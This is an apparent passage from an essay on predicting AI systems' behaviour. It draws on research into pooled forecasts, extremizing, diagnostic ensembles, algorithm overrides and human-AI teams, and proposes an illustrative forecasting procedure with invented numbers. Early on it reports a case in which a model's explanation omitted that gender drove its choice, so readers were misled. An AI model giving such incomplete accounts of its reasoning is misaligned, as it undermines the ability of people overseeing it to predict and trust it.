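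People who all read the same misleading explanation are likely to make the same large error. In the car dilemma from Mayne and colleagues, GPT-5.2's explanation didn't mention gender, so readers had no warning that the model would swerve once the men and women traded places. Ten readers who believed the explanation might each have said there was a 90 percent chance that the car would go straight again. Their average would also be 90 percent, and their agreement would make it look more reliable than it was.

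However, people who read the same text don't all make the same errors. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) points out that people who study the same articles about an election may use different information from them. Combining their forecasts removes much of the error from each person's reading, but none of the error from the text itself.

Suppose the explanation accounts for 0.6 of the variance in forecast error and the individual reader for 0.4. If ten people read the same explanation, the error variance of their average forecast is 0.6 + 0.4/10, or 0.64. If five of them instead read a second explanation whose errors are unrelated to those of the first, the variance falls to 0.6/2 + 0.4/10, or 0.34. Adding more readers of the first explanation could not bring it below 0.6, so a second explanation would help far more.

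Real explanations are unlikely to have unrelated errors, since several explanations from the same model may all omit the same influence. Adding an explanation from a different model may work better, since Mayne and colleagues found that these helped predictors almost as much as the target model's own. In their example of the employee who might leave, GPT-5.2's explanation led all five AI predictors to the right answer, while Claude's led all five to the wrong one. If some predictors had read one explanation and some the other, they would have disagreed, which would at least have signaled doubt. But in the car dilemma, neither model's explanation mentioned gender, so mixing them probably wouldn't have helped.

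Giving forecasters different kinds of evidence seems more promising. Some could see an explanation while others see the model's past answers to similar cases, including pairs that differ only in gender. The second group might be less accurate individually and still improve the average. If two forecasters' errors are unrelated, the average of their forecasts is more accurate than the better forecaster alone, as long as the other's error variance is less than three times as large.

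### Weighting by track record

A plain average gives a careless reader as much influence as a skilled one. The obvious remedy is to give more weight to people who have predicted well before. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that weights people by their accuracy, defined as one minus their average Brier score, and by how often they update their forecasts. Someone who gave probabilities of 0.5 and 0.7 to two events that both happened has an accuracy of 0.83. A newcomer is assigned 0.75, the accuracy of someone who always says 50 percent, so even a perfect record earns at most a third more weight than no record.

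We should be cautious about giving more weight to forecasters who do well early, because they may only have been lucky. Suppose 20 people are equally skilled and each gets 70 percent of questions right in the long run. The chance that at least one of them gets nine or more of the first ten right is 96 percent. If we mistake that person for an expert and weight their forecasts heavily, we lose much of the benefit of having a group. For example, giving one of ten equally skilled, independent forecasters half of the total weight raises the pooled error variance from 0.10 to 0.28 times that of a single forecaster.

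According to *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012), complex methods of combining forecasts need more past data than human experts usually provide, and the prevailing view is that simple averages usually do better. Dawes found a similar pattern in prediction formulas, where equal weights beat fitted weights when there were few cases. When people predict a language model's behavior, a long record of their past forecasts may also become misleading when the developer releases a new version.

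Track records can identify good forecasters when they are long enough. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes how the Good Judgment Project picked its 60 best forecasters after a year with 85 scored questions and put them in teams of 12. These "superforecasters" beat every other group by a wide margin in the second year, when their scores should have fallen back toward the average if they had only been lucky. Some of that lead may have come from working with other excellent forecasters, but people who had merely been lucky would have had little to teach one another.

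### Extremizing

Averages of probabilities are often too close to 50 percent. One reason is that someone who should say 95 percent can be too high by at most 5 points but too low by as many as 95, so random errors pull the average toward the middle.

The other reason is that each person may know something the others don't. Suppose yes and no are equally likely at first, and two people each see a separate piece of evidence that raises the probability of yes to 70 percent. Each piece multiplies the odds of yes by 7/3. Someone who saw both would put the odds at 49 to 9, or about 84 percent, but the average of the two forecasts is 70 percent.

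Extremizing corrects for this by pushing the average away from 50 percent. A common formula is

p* = pᵃ / [pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ]

where p is the average forecast and a, which is greater than 1, sets the strength of the push. With a = 2, a forecast of 0.70 becomes 0.84, which is exactly right for two people with separate evidence.

If two people each forecast 70 percent from the same evidence, the true probability is still 70 percent, and extremizing to 84 percent would add about 0.02 to the expected Brier score. Staying at 70 percent when their evidence is separate would add the same amount. Whether to extremize therefore depends on how much evidence the forecasters share, and people who have all read one explanation share a great deal. If that explanation is misleading, extremizing makes the combined forecast more confidently wrong.

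### Results from forecasting tournaments

The Good Judgment Project provides most of the evidence on how these methods perform. Satopää and colleagues analyzed four years of its volunteers' yes-or-no forecasts and separated three ways pooling can improve accuracy: reducing random error (noise), reducing systematic error (bias), and combining information that different people hold.

Simple averaging improved forecasts almost entirely by reducing noise. For untrained people working alone, 30 days before the outcome was known, the reduction in noise improved the expected Brier score by about 0.07. Averaging also pulled forecasts toward 50 percent and lost individual information, which together worsened the score by about 0.02. The net gain of 0.05 was larger than the gain from the project's short training course.

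Most of the gain came from the first few people. The researchers tried groups of 5 to 75, and larger groups of untrained people were only slightly more accurate. Shared errors would produce this pattern. If the correlation between people's errors were 0.6, for instance, averaging 5 forecasts would reduce the error variance to 68% of one person's, and averaging 75 would reduce it only to 61%.

Researchers can lessen the pull toward 50 percent by converting the probabilities to an unbounded scale, averaging them there, and converting the result back. On the probit scale, which is based on the normal curve, forecasts of 50 and 99 percent average to 88 percent rather than 74.5. This method removed nearly all of the bias that averaging the probabilities directly had added.

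The best method overall was a Bayesian one that typically extremized the probit average. About half of its gain came from reducing noise, and the rest came from reducing bias and combining information. But when nearly everyone in the group came from the same team, it did worse than the probit average. Teammates had already shared what they knew, so their remaining disagreements were mostly noise, and the method treated some of that noise as private knowledge. This is direct evidence that extremizing can reduce accuracy, though the teammates' pooled forecasts were still more accurate than their individual ones.

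An earlier extremizing method, tested in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014), used a formula with one adjustable parameter. It beat several widely used alternatives on forecasts of 69 events by more than 1,300 experts. According to Mellers and colleagues, the project's best algorithm combined most of these ideas by giving forecasters different weights, discounting older forecasts and extremizing the result.

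Shared error might seem to be a reason for keeping forecasters apart, but the project's experiments show what that would cost. Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned people to work alone, to work alone while seeing the distribution of others' forecasts, or to work in teams. People who saw others' forecasts did better than those who didn't, and team members did better still. In the last week before questions closed in the second year, untrained people working alone had an average Brier score of 0.13, compared with 0.08 for untrained team members and 0.035 for superforecasters. (The paper's figures are twice as large because its scale runs from 0 to 2.)

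These are individual scores, so they don't show whether pooled forecasts from team members are more accurate than pooled forecasts from people who worked alone. Discussion gives everyone more information but can also lead them to make the same mistake. One question was whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian by the end of 2011. Nearly everyone thought it unlikely, until a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer in December. Trained teams scored worse on this question than untrained people working alone. A group could keep some of the benefits of both independence and discussion by recording private forecasts before discussing them.

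### Pooled diagnoses

Pooling has also helped doctors in tasks closer to clinical prediction. In *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015) used several rules to combine radiologists' independent readings of mammograms, such as majority vote or a quorum in which a set number of radiologists had to favor recalling the patient. Every rule they tried caught more of the cancers and raised fewer false alarms than single radiologists did.

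According to the paper's subtitle, the group outperformed even the best radiologist. That is possible only if the members are similar enough in skill. If three doctors err independently and are each right 80 percent of the time, their majority will be right about 90 percent of the time. If instead one is right 90 percent of the time and the other two 60 percent, the majority will be right only 79 percent of the time, which is worse than the best doctor alone.

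Pooling also works when doctors have to name a disease rather than choose between yes and no. Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, merged doctors' ranked lists of possible diagnoses for online practice cases. Groups of two were significantly more accurate than individuals, and accuracy rose with group size up to nine. Groups of nonspecialists also beat individual specialists on cases in the specialists' fields.

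In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) added AI models to such groups. They used 2,133 written cases and 40,762 lists of diagnoses from doctors on the same platform, and had five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, list five diagnoses for each case. A diagnosis earned one point if it was first on a list, half a point if it was second, a third if it was third, and so on. The researchers multiplied these points by a weight based on the source's accuracy. Each AI model had its own weight, but all doctors shared one, because many had diagnosed too few cases to measure their individual accuracy reliably.

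Groups that mixed doctors and AI models were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only models. Adding the best AI model to a group of doctors helped more than adding another doctor. Adding one doctor to any of the five AI models also improved accuracy, even though four of the models were more accurate than the average doctor.

The mixture worked because doctors and models often missed different diagnoses:

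| Who missed the correct diagnosis | Share of cases missed | Who else listed it | Share of those misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One doctor | 49% | One AI model | 31–51% |
| Five doctors together | 22% | One AI model | 17–32% |
| One AI model | 34–54% | One doctor | 30–38% |
| One AI model | 34–54% | Five doctors together | 55–65% |

Doctors were more likely to miss a case if a model had missed it too. A single doctor listed the correct diagnosis in 51 percent of all cases but in only 30 to 38 percent of those a model had missed, depending on which of the five models it was, presumably because some cases are hard for everyone. Still, the models agreed with each other more than with doctors, especially when the models were wrong, so adding a doctor brought more variety than adding another model.

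Doctors may have missed some diagnoses because their lists were shorter, since they could submit a single diagnosis while the models always gave five. But shorter lists can't explain the whole benefit of pooling doctors. In the cases a model had missed, groups of five doctors put the correct diagnosis first 27 to 36 percent of the time, compared with 20 to 26 percent for one doctor. The models are also old now, and doctors helped the best one least, so they might add less to current models.

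### Teams of professionals and teams of bots

Forecasting tournaments now let us compare pooled people with pooled machines. In the first months of 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus had ten professional forecasters, chosen for their records on the site, answer 99 questions about events such as gasoline prices and company announcements. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* compares them with a team of the ten AI bots that had done best on other questions. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts. If the event happened, the bot team's score was

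100 × ln(bot team's probability / professionals' probability)

The bots' average score was roughly −20 in the second quarter of 2025. A score of −20 means that they gave the actual outcome a probability about 18 percent lower, in relative terms, than the professionals did. Their average was −1.25 in spring 2026, with a margin of error of 3.6 points. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports −0.26 for the following season. Neither of these later scores is statistically distinguishable from zero.

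Pooling was important to the bots' success. In spring, nine of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. On the shared questions, the professionals averaged 22.6 points each and the ten highest-ranked bots averaged 17.3, but the gap between the teams was only about one point. The professionals could see and discuss one another's forecasts, so they had probably converged before anyone took the median. The bots worked separately, so their forecasts probably differed more and gained more from pooling. By summer, only four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

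Adding more bots did not keep helping. In Metaculus's spring analysis, the top bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, and teams of two to ten scored around −2, a difference that could be noise. Much larger teams did clearly worse. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Choosing the ten best bots by their scores on other questions is a crude form of weighting that gives the other bots a weight of zero. It worked here because the bots differed greatly in skill and Metaculus could rank them on about 200 other questions from the same season.

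Other comparisons put AI models close to skilled people. The Forecasting Research Institute concludes, in a piece of the same name, that AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, describes an earlier study in which the median of 12 language models was statistically indistinguishable from a crowd of 925 people, though on only 31 questions. Douven expects pooling to help models if their outputs are diverse enough, but notes that people have much more varied backgrounds.

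### Pooling predictions of an AI system

All of these forecasts concern patients or world events. No published study seems to have pooled people's predictions of how an AI system will behave and measured the gain in accuracy. Wen and colleagues came close when they took a majority vote of five experts, but the experts were predicting the results of experiments, not a particular model's responses.

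Researchers might be able to start with existing data. In the study by Popowski and colleagues, about 50 people predicted what each social media algorithm would do. If enough of them judged the same pairs of posts, researchers could check whether a majority vote cancels out individual errors. Many participants predicted fairly well using wrong theories, and a group whose members rely on different imperfect clues, such as retweets and post length, could do better than any one of them. If nearly everyone relied on the same clue, voting would add little.

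A new experiment could test directly whether varied explanations help. Researchers would randomly give each reader one of several explanations of the same answer and collect probabilities for the model's next answers. They would then compare how strongly errors correlate between people who read the same explanation and between people who read different ones. The more the correlation drops when the explanations differ, the more a group would gain from splitting the explanations among its members.

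## Mechanical aids and human exceptions to them

Pooling cancels some of the errors in people's forecasts, but each person still weighs the evidence informally. Mechanical aids take over part of that work. They differ in how much they leave to the person:

- A base-rate table shows how often an outcome occurred in similar cases. The person decides which cases are similar and how far to depart from the rate.
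- A checklist names the things to look at but doesn't say how to weigh them.
- With separate ratings and a fixed rule, people judge each part of a case and arithmetic produces the forecast. Midwives and doctors do this when they give a newborn 0, 1 or 2 points each for heart rate, breathing, reflexes, muscle tone and color, and add up the points.
- With a statistical forecast, the calculation is already complete, and the person only decides whether to override it.

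The red warning about unusual apartments was in effect a one-item checklist. A checklist for predicting a language model's behavior could include whether its explanation mentions the detail that has changed. That item would have alerted readers in the car dilemma, where GPT-5.2's explanation didn't mention gender.

How an aid presents its forecast may also affect how much people defer to it. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides* describes a scale by the economist Alex Albright that starts with no algorithmic information and moves to predictions, then predictions with recommendations, and finally rules that dictate the outcome. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases, perhaps because a decision that follows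 a recommendation is easier to defend if things go wrong. People may therefore defer more to an aid that recommends predicting yes than to one that gives a 60 percent chance, even if both use the same data.

### Structured assessment

*The Mediating Assessments Protocol*, a passage from the book *Noise* by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, recommends a structured way to make complicated judgments. Noise here means unwanted variation, as when two interviewers rate the same applicant differently. Kahneman and Sibony had introduced the protocol with Dan Lovallo in MIT Sloan Management Review's *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions*, drawing on research about hiring. It has six main steps:

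1. Before examining the case, divide the decision into a few separate questions. An employer might ask about an applicant's technical skill, reliability and writing.
2. Where possible, answer each question by taking an outside view, which means comparing the case with similar ones.
3. While analyzing the case, keep the answers independent, so that a good impression of someone's writing doesn't raise the rating for reliability.
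4. In the meeting that makes the decision, review each question separately.
5. On each question, have people give their own ratings first, then discuss them, then rate again.
6. Form an overall judgment only after going through all the questions. Intuition may play a part at this point.

In an article carried by the NZ Herald, Kahneman said that an essential purpose of the protocol is "to delay intuition". But the last step still allows intuition, and research on selection suggests that a formula would do better there. In *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013) combined 25 samples in which experts and formulas predicted how well employees or students would do. The table shows the average correlations between predictions and outcomes.

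| Outcome | Formulas | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| Promotion and advancement | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in training | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Grades | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| Other academic outcomes | 0.47 | 0.46 |

Many of the formulas used human ratings of interviews and work exercises, so people supplied useful ratings and then lost accuracy by combining them informally. The experts knew the jobs and organizations, and often had more information than the formulas used. But when Kuncel and colleagues applied their strictest correction for fitting weights to small samples, the formulas' advantage disappeared for two of the five outcomes. The comparison also doesn't show how well experts would do if they followed the whole protocol, or if they saw the formula's forecast and could override it.

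### Overrides in hiring and bail

Grove and Meehl knew of no research on whether people could beat a formula by departing from it only in broken-leg cases. Two field studies have since examined many real overrides, but people in both could override for any reason.

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test labeled each applicant green, yellow or red, and managers could ignore it. The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone while a better-scoring applicant went unhired. On average, managers made about 22 percent of the exceptions they could have made. Managers with an exception rate one standard deviation higher hired workers whose stays were 6 to 7 percent shorter.

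The test lengthened workers' stays by about 26 percent at locations with an average exception rate, but by only about 9 percent where the rate was one standard deviation higher. Some apparent exceptions may have been forced by applicants turning down offers, which the data don't record. The researchers therefore looked at applicants whom managers had passed over and hired later. Green applicants stayed about 14 percent longer than the red applicants hired ahead of them, and yellow applicants about 12 percent longer. Exceptions didn't bring in noticeably more productive workers either.

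This study compared managers with one another, so it doesn't show how many beat the test. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) estimated the share of judges who beat an algorithm, among 62 bail judges who handled 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city. The algorithm gave each defendant points for facts such as age and prior convictions, and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 18 percent of its recommendations overall and 54 percent of its recommendations to detain.

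A judge who overrides the algorithm may simply be more willing to take risks, so the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. They also couldn't observe whether jailed defendants would have skipped court if released. The court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so the researchers could estimate these outcomes from the records of judges who released nearly all defendants with similar scores.

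Letting judges override an algorithm raised by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent, the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent of judges did no better than they would have by choosing overrides at random.

The better judges had no more experience than the others and overrode the algorithm about as often, in cases that looked similar on the facts it used. The two groups seem to have differed in how they used other information. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on release had been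 arrested for a violent crime.

Some people can therefore improve on a formula, but it is hard to know whom to trust with overrides. Even with about 600 cases per judge on average, the estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to identify the good ones reliably. The results don't rule out the policy Grove and Meehl had in mind, which was to override only in very clear exceptions, because judges who override nearly a fifth of recommendations aren't following it.

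### When people and AI do better together

Overriding a formula is one way of combining a person with a machine. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analyzed 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. In over 95 percent of the systems, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), by the same researchers, covers newer experiments with generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. The table gives the average difference in standard deviations, where a positive number means the combination did better.

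| Combination compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Whichever did better alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

AI helped people, but on average the stronger of the two did better alone than they did together. Acting on this requires knowing beforehand which one is stronger, and choosing the higher of two noisy scores sets the standard slightly too high. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect among studies from 2022 and 2023, which might have meant the problem was fading. The 2026 result is evidence against that, although only 171 of its 1,955 effect sizes allow the comparison with AI alone, and AI agents did the searching and data extraction with only limited human checks.

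In the 2024 analysis, when people were better alone, people and AI together did better than people alone by an average of 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better alone, the combination did worse than the AI by an average of 0.54. One experiment tested the same kind of assistance on different tasks. In classifying birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 69 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at recognizing when the AI is wrong.

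Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, but in the 2026 one they were associated with larger gains over people alone. Feedback may determine whether explanations help. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) reexamined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 included conditions in which people learned the correct answers. When people had both explanations and feedback, human-AI combinations tended to outperform the better of the human or the AI alone by 0.30 standard deviations, but with explanations and no feedback they fell short by 0.31. The 0.30 estimate is based on 24 effect sizes and its uncertainty range includes zero, and none of the studies varied feedback experimentally.

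People can still add accuracy despite these losses. When researchers merged doctors' diagnoses with those of AI models by a fixed rule, the mixed groups beat groups of only doctors or only models. Berger and colleagues note that the gains from statistically combining independent human and AI judgments are well documented. The losses may come from letting one party see the other's answer and weigh the two informally, which resembles how Meehl's clinicians lost accuracy.

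### Why people reject or accept formulas

An accurate formula helps only if people use it. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2014) found that people often avoid an algorithm after watching it make forecasts, even if they have seen it outperform a human forecaster. They lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

Other researchers have often cited this work as showing that people distrust algorithms in general. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, point out that participants who hadn't seen the algorithm perform chose it more often than a human forecast. In one of their own experiments, 202 people guessed someone's weight from a photograph, received advice, and guessed again. The researchers measured how far each person moved toward the advice:

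Weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

Everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was the average guess of 415 earlier participants. On average, people moved 45% of the way from their first guess to the advice when the researchers attributed it to an algorithm, and 30% when they attributed it to other people. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds would therefore move to 152 with the algorithm's advice and 149 with other people's. The true weight was 164 pounds, so both groups should have moved further.

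The preference for algorithms weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. National security professionals who regularly made forecasts gave algorithmic advice less weight than laypeople did, and were less accurate as a result. The two lines of research are compatible if people start out willing to use a formula but abandon it once they see it fail or feel that they know better. Both reactions are likely when people predict an AI system's behavior. A rule that correctly gives a 70 percent chance will appear wrong three times in ten, and the forecaster will see each failure within seconds.

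*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports experiments in which participants were considerably more likely to choose an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even when the researchers severely restricted the changes. Participants performed better as a result.

Small adjustments also do little harm, because the Brier score's penalty for poor calibration grows with the square of the gap between the forecast and the true probability. If the formula's forecast is right, moving it by 10 percentage points worsens the expected score by only 0.01, while moving it from 80 to 20 percent worsens it by 0.36. A limit on adjustments therefore prevents the most harmful mistakes, but it also prevents people from responding fully to a real broken leg.

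### A proposed procedure for forecasting an AI system

These findings suggest a procedure for predicting what a language model will do. The procedure is only a proposal, and its numbers are invented. Suppose a shop uses a model to decide refund requests. The model decides one request and explains why, and a forecaster then predicts whether it will give the same answer to a request that differs in one detail.

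The shop first measures the base rate by running the model on 200 pairs of old requests. The model gives both requests the same answer in 140 of the pairs, or 70 percent.

Next, someone who knows neither this rate nor the model's second answer rates the explanation of the first. The only question is whether it states a criterion that settles the new request. Suppose the model refunded a kettle because the customer reported a fault within 14 days. If the new customer took 10 days, the criterion implies the same answer, and if the new customer took 20 days, it implies a different one. An explanation that says only that the request seemed reasonable contains no usable criterion. The 200 pairs might turn out as follows:

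| Rating | Answer stayed the same | Answer changed | Share that stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion implies the same answer | 84 | 12 | 87.5% |
| No criterion applies | 42 | 18 | 70% |
| Criterion implies a different answer | 14 | 30 | 32% |

For new refund requests, the fixed rule is to forecast the percentage in the last column. On these 200 pairs, that gives a Brier score of about 0.16, compared with 0.21 for always forecasting 70 percent. The shop chose the percentages to fit these pairs, so it should check the improvement on new ones.

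The ratings can also be used for requests with a different base rate, by working in odds:

New odds = base-rate odds × (rating's share of unchanged cases / rating's share of changed cases)

A criterion that implies the same answer appears in 84 of the 140 unchanged cases (60 percent) and in 12 of the 60 changed ones (20 percent), so it multiplies the odds of an unchanged answer by 3. If the model repeats its answer on only half of warranty claims, such a criterion raises the odds from 1 to 1 to 3 to 1, or 75 percent. This assumes that explanations are as informative about warranty claims as about refunds. Mayne and colleagues found large differences between kinds of case, so the shop would have to test the assumption.

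Forecasters may then move the rule's forecast by up to 10 percentage points without giving a reason. For a larger change, they must record the rule's forecast, their own forecast and a reason before they see the answer. A good reason might be that the shop rewrote the model's instructions yesterday.

Finally, the shop scores the recorded exceptions. Suppose that 400 forecasts include 40 of them:

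| Reason for the exception | Number | Rule's Brier score | Forecaster's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model or instructions changed | 10 | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| Case seemed unusual | 30 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| All exceptions | 40 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

Overall, the exceptions made the forecasts worse, but exceptions based on a known change to the model made forecasts much better. The shop would keep allowing exceptions for known changes and stop allowing those made because a case seems unusual. It would check both decisions on the next batch, because with only ten cases, luck may explain part of the difference. It would also measure the base rate again after each change to the model.

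Sorting exceptions by reason lets the shop combine the records of all its forecasters, which helps because even 600 cases per judge were too few to identify the good judges. The shop's task is easier than the bail researchers' in one respect, because it can run the model on every request and so has no missing outcomes.

Most of the evidence for these steps comes from other fields:

- The Good Judgment Project taught forecasters to start from base rates, as part of training that improved their predictions of world politics.
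- Fixed rules for combining separate ratings have outperformed informal judgment in hiring, university admissions and psychiatric hospitals. For AI systems, there are only hints that the proposed rating is the right one, such as the comments from Hong and Roth's volunteers, who found explanations most useful when they stated a criterion that settled the new question.
- Limited adjustments made people more willing to use an algorithm in the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, who didn't ask them to predict a language model.

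Recording exceptions and tallying how often each kind of reason for them proves right has the least support. Grove and Meehl recommended counting hits and misses, but the hiring and bail studies examined overrides only after the fact. Neither tested whether managers or judges would override more wisely if they had to write down their reasons and later saw these tallies.
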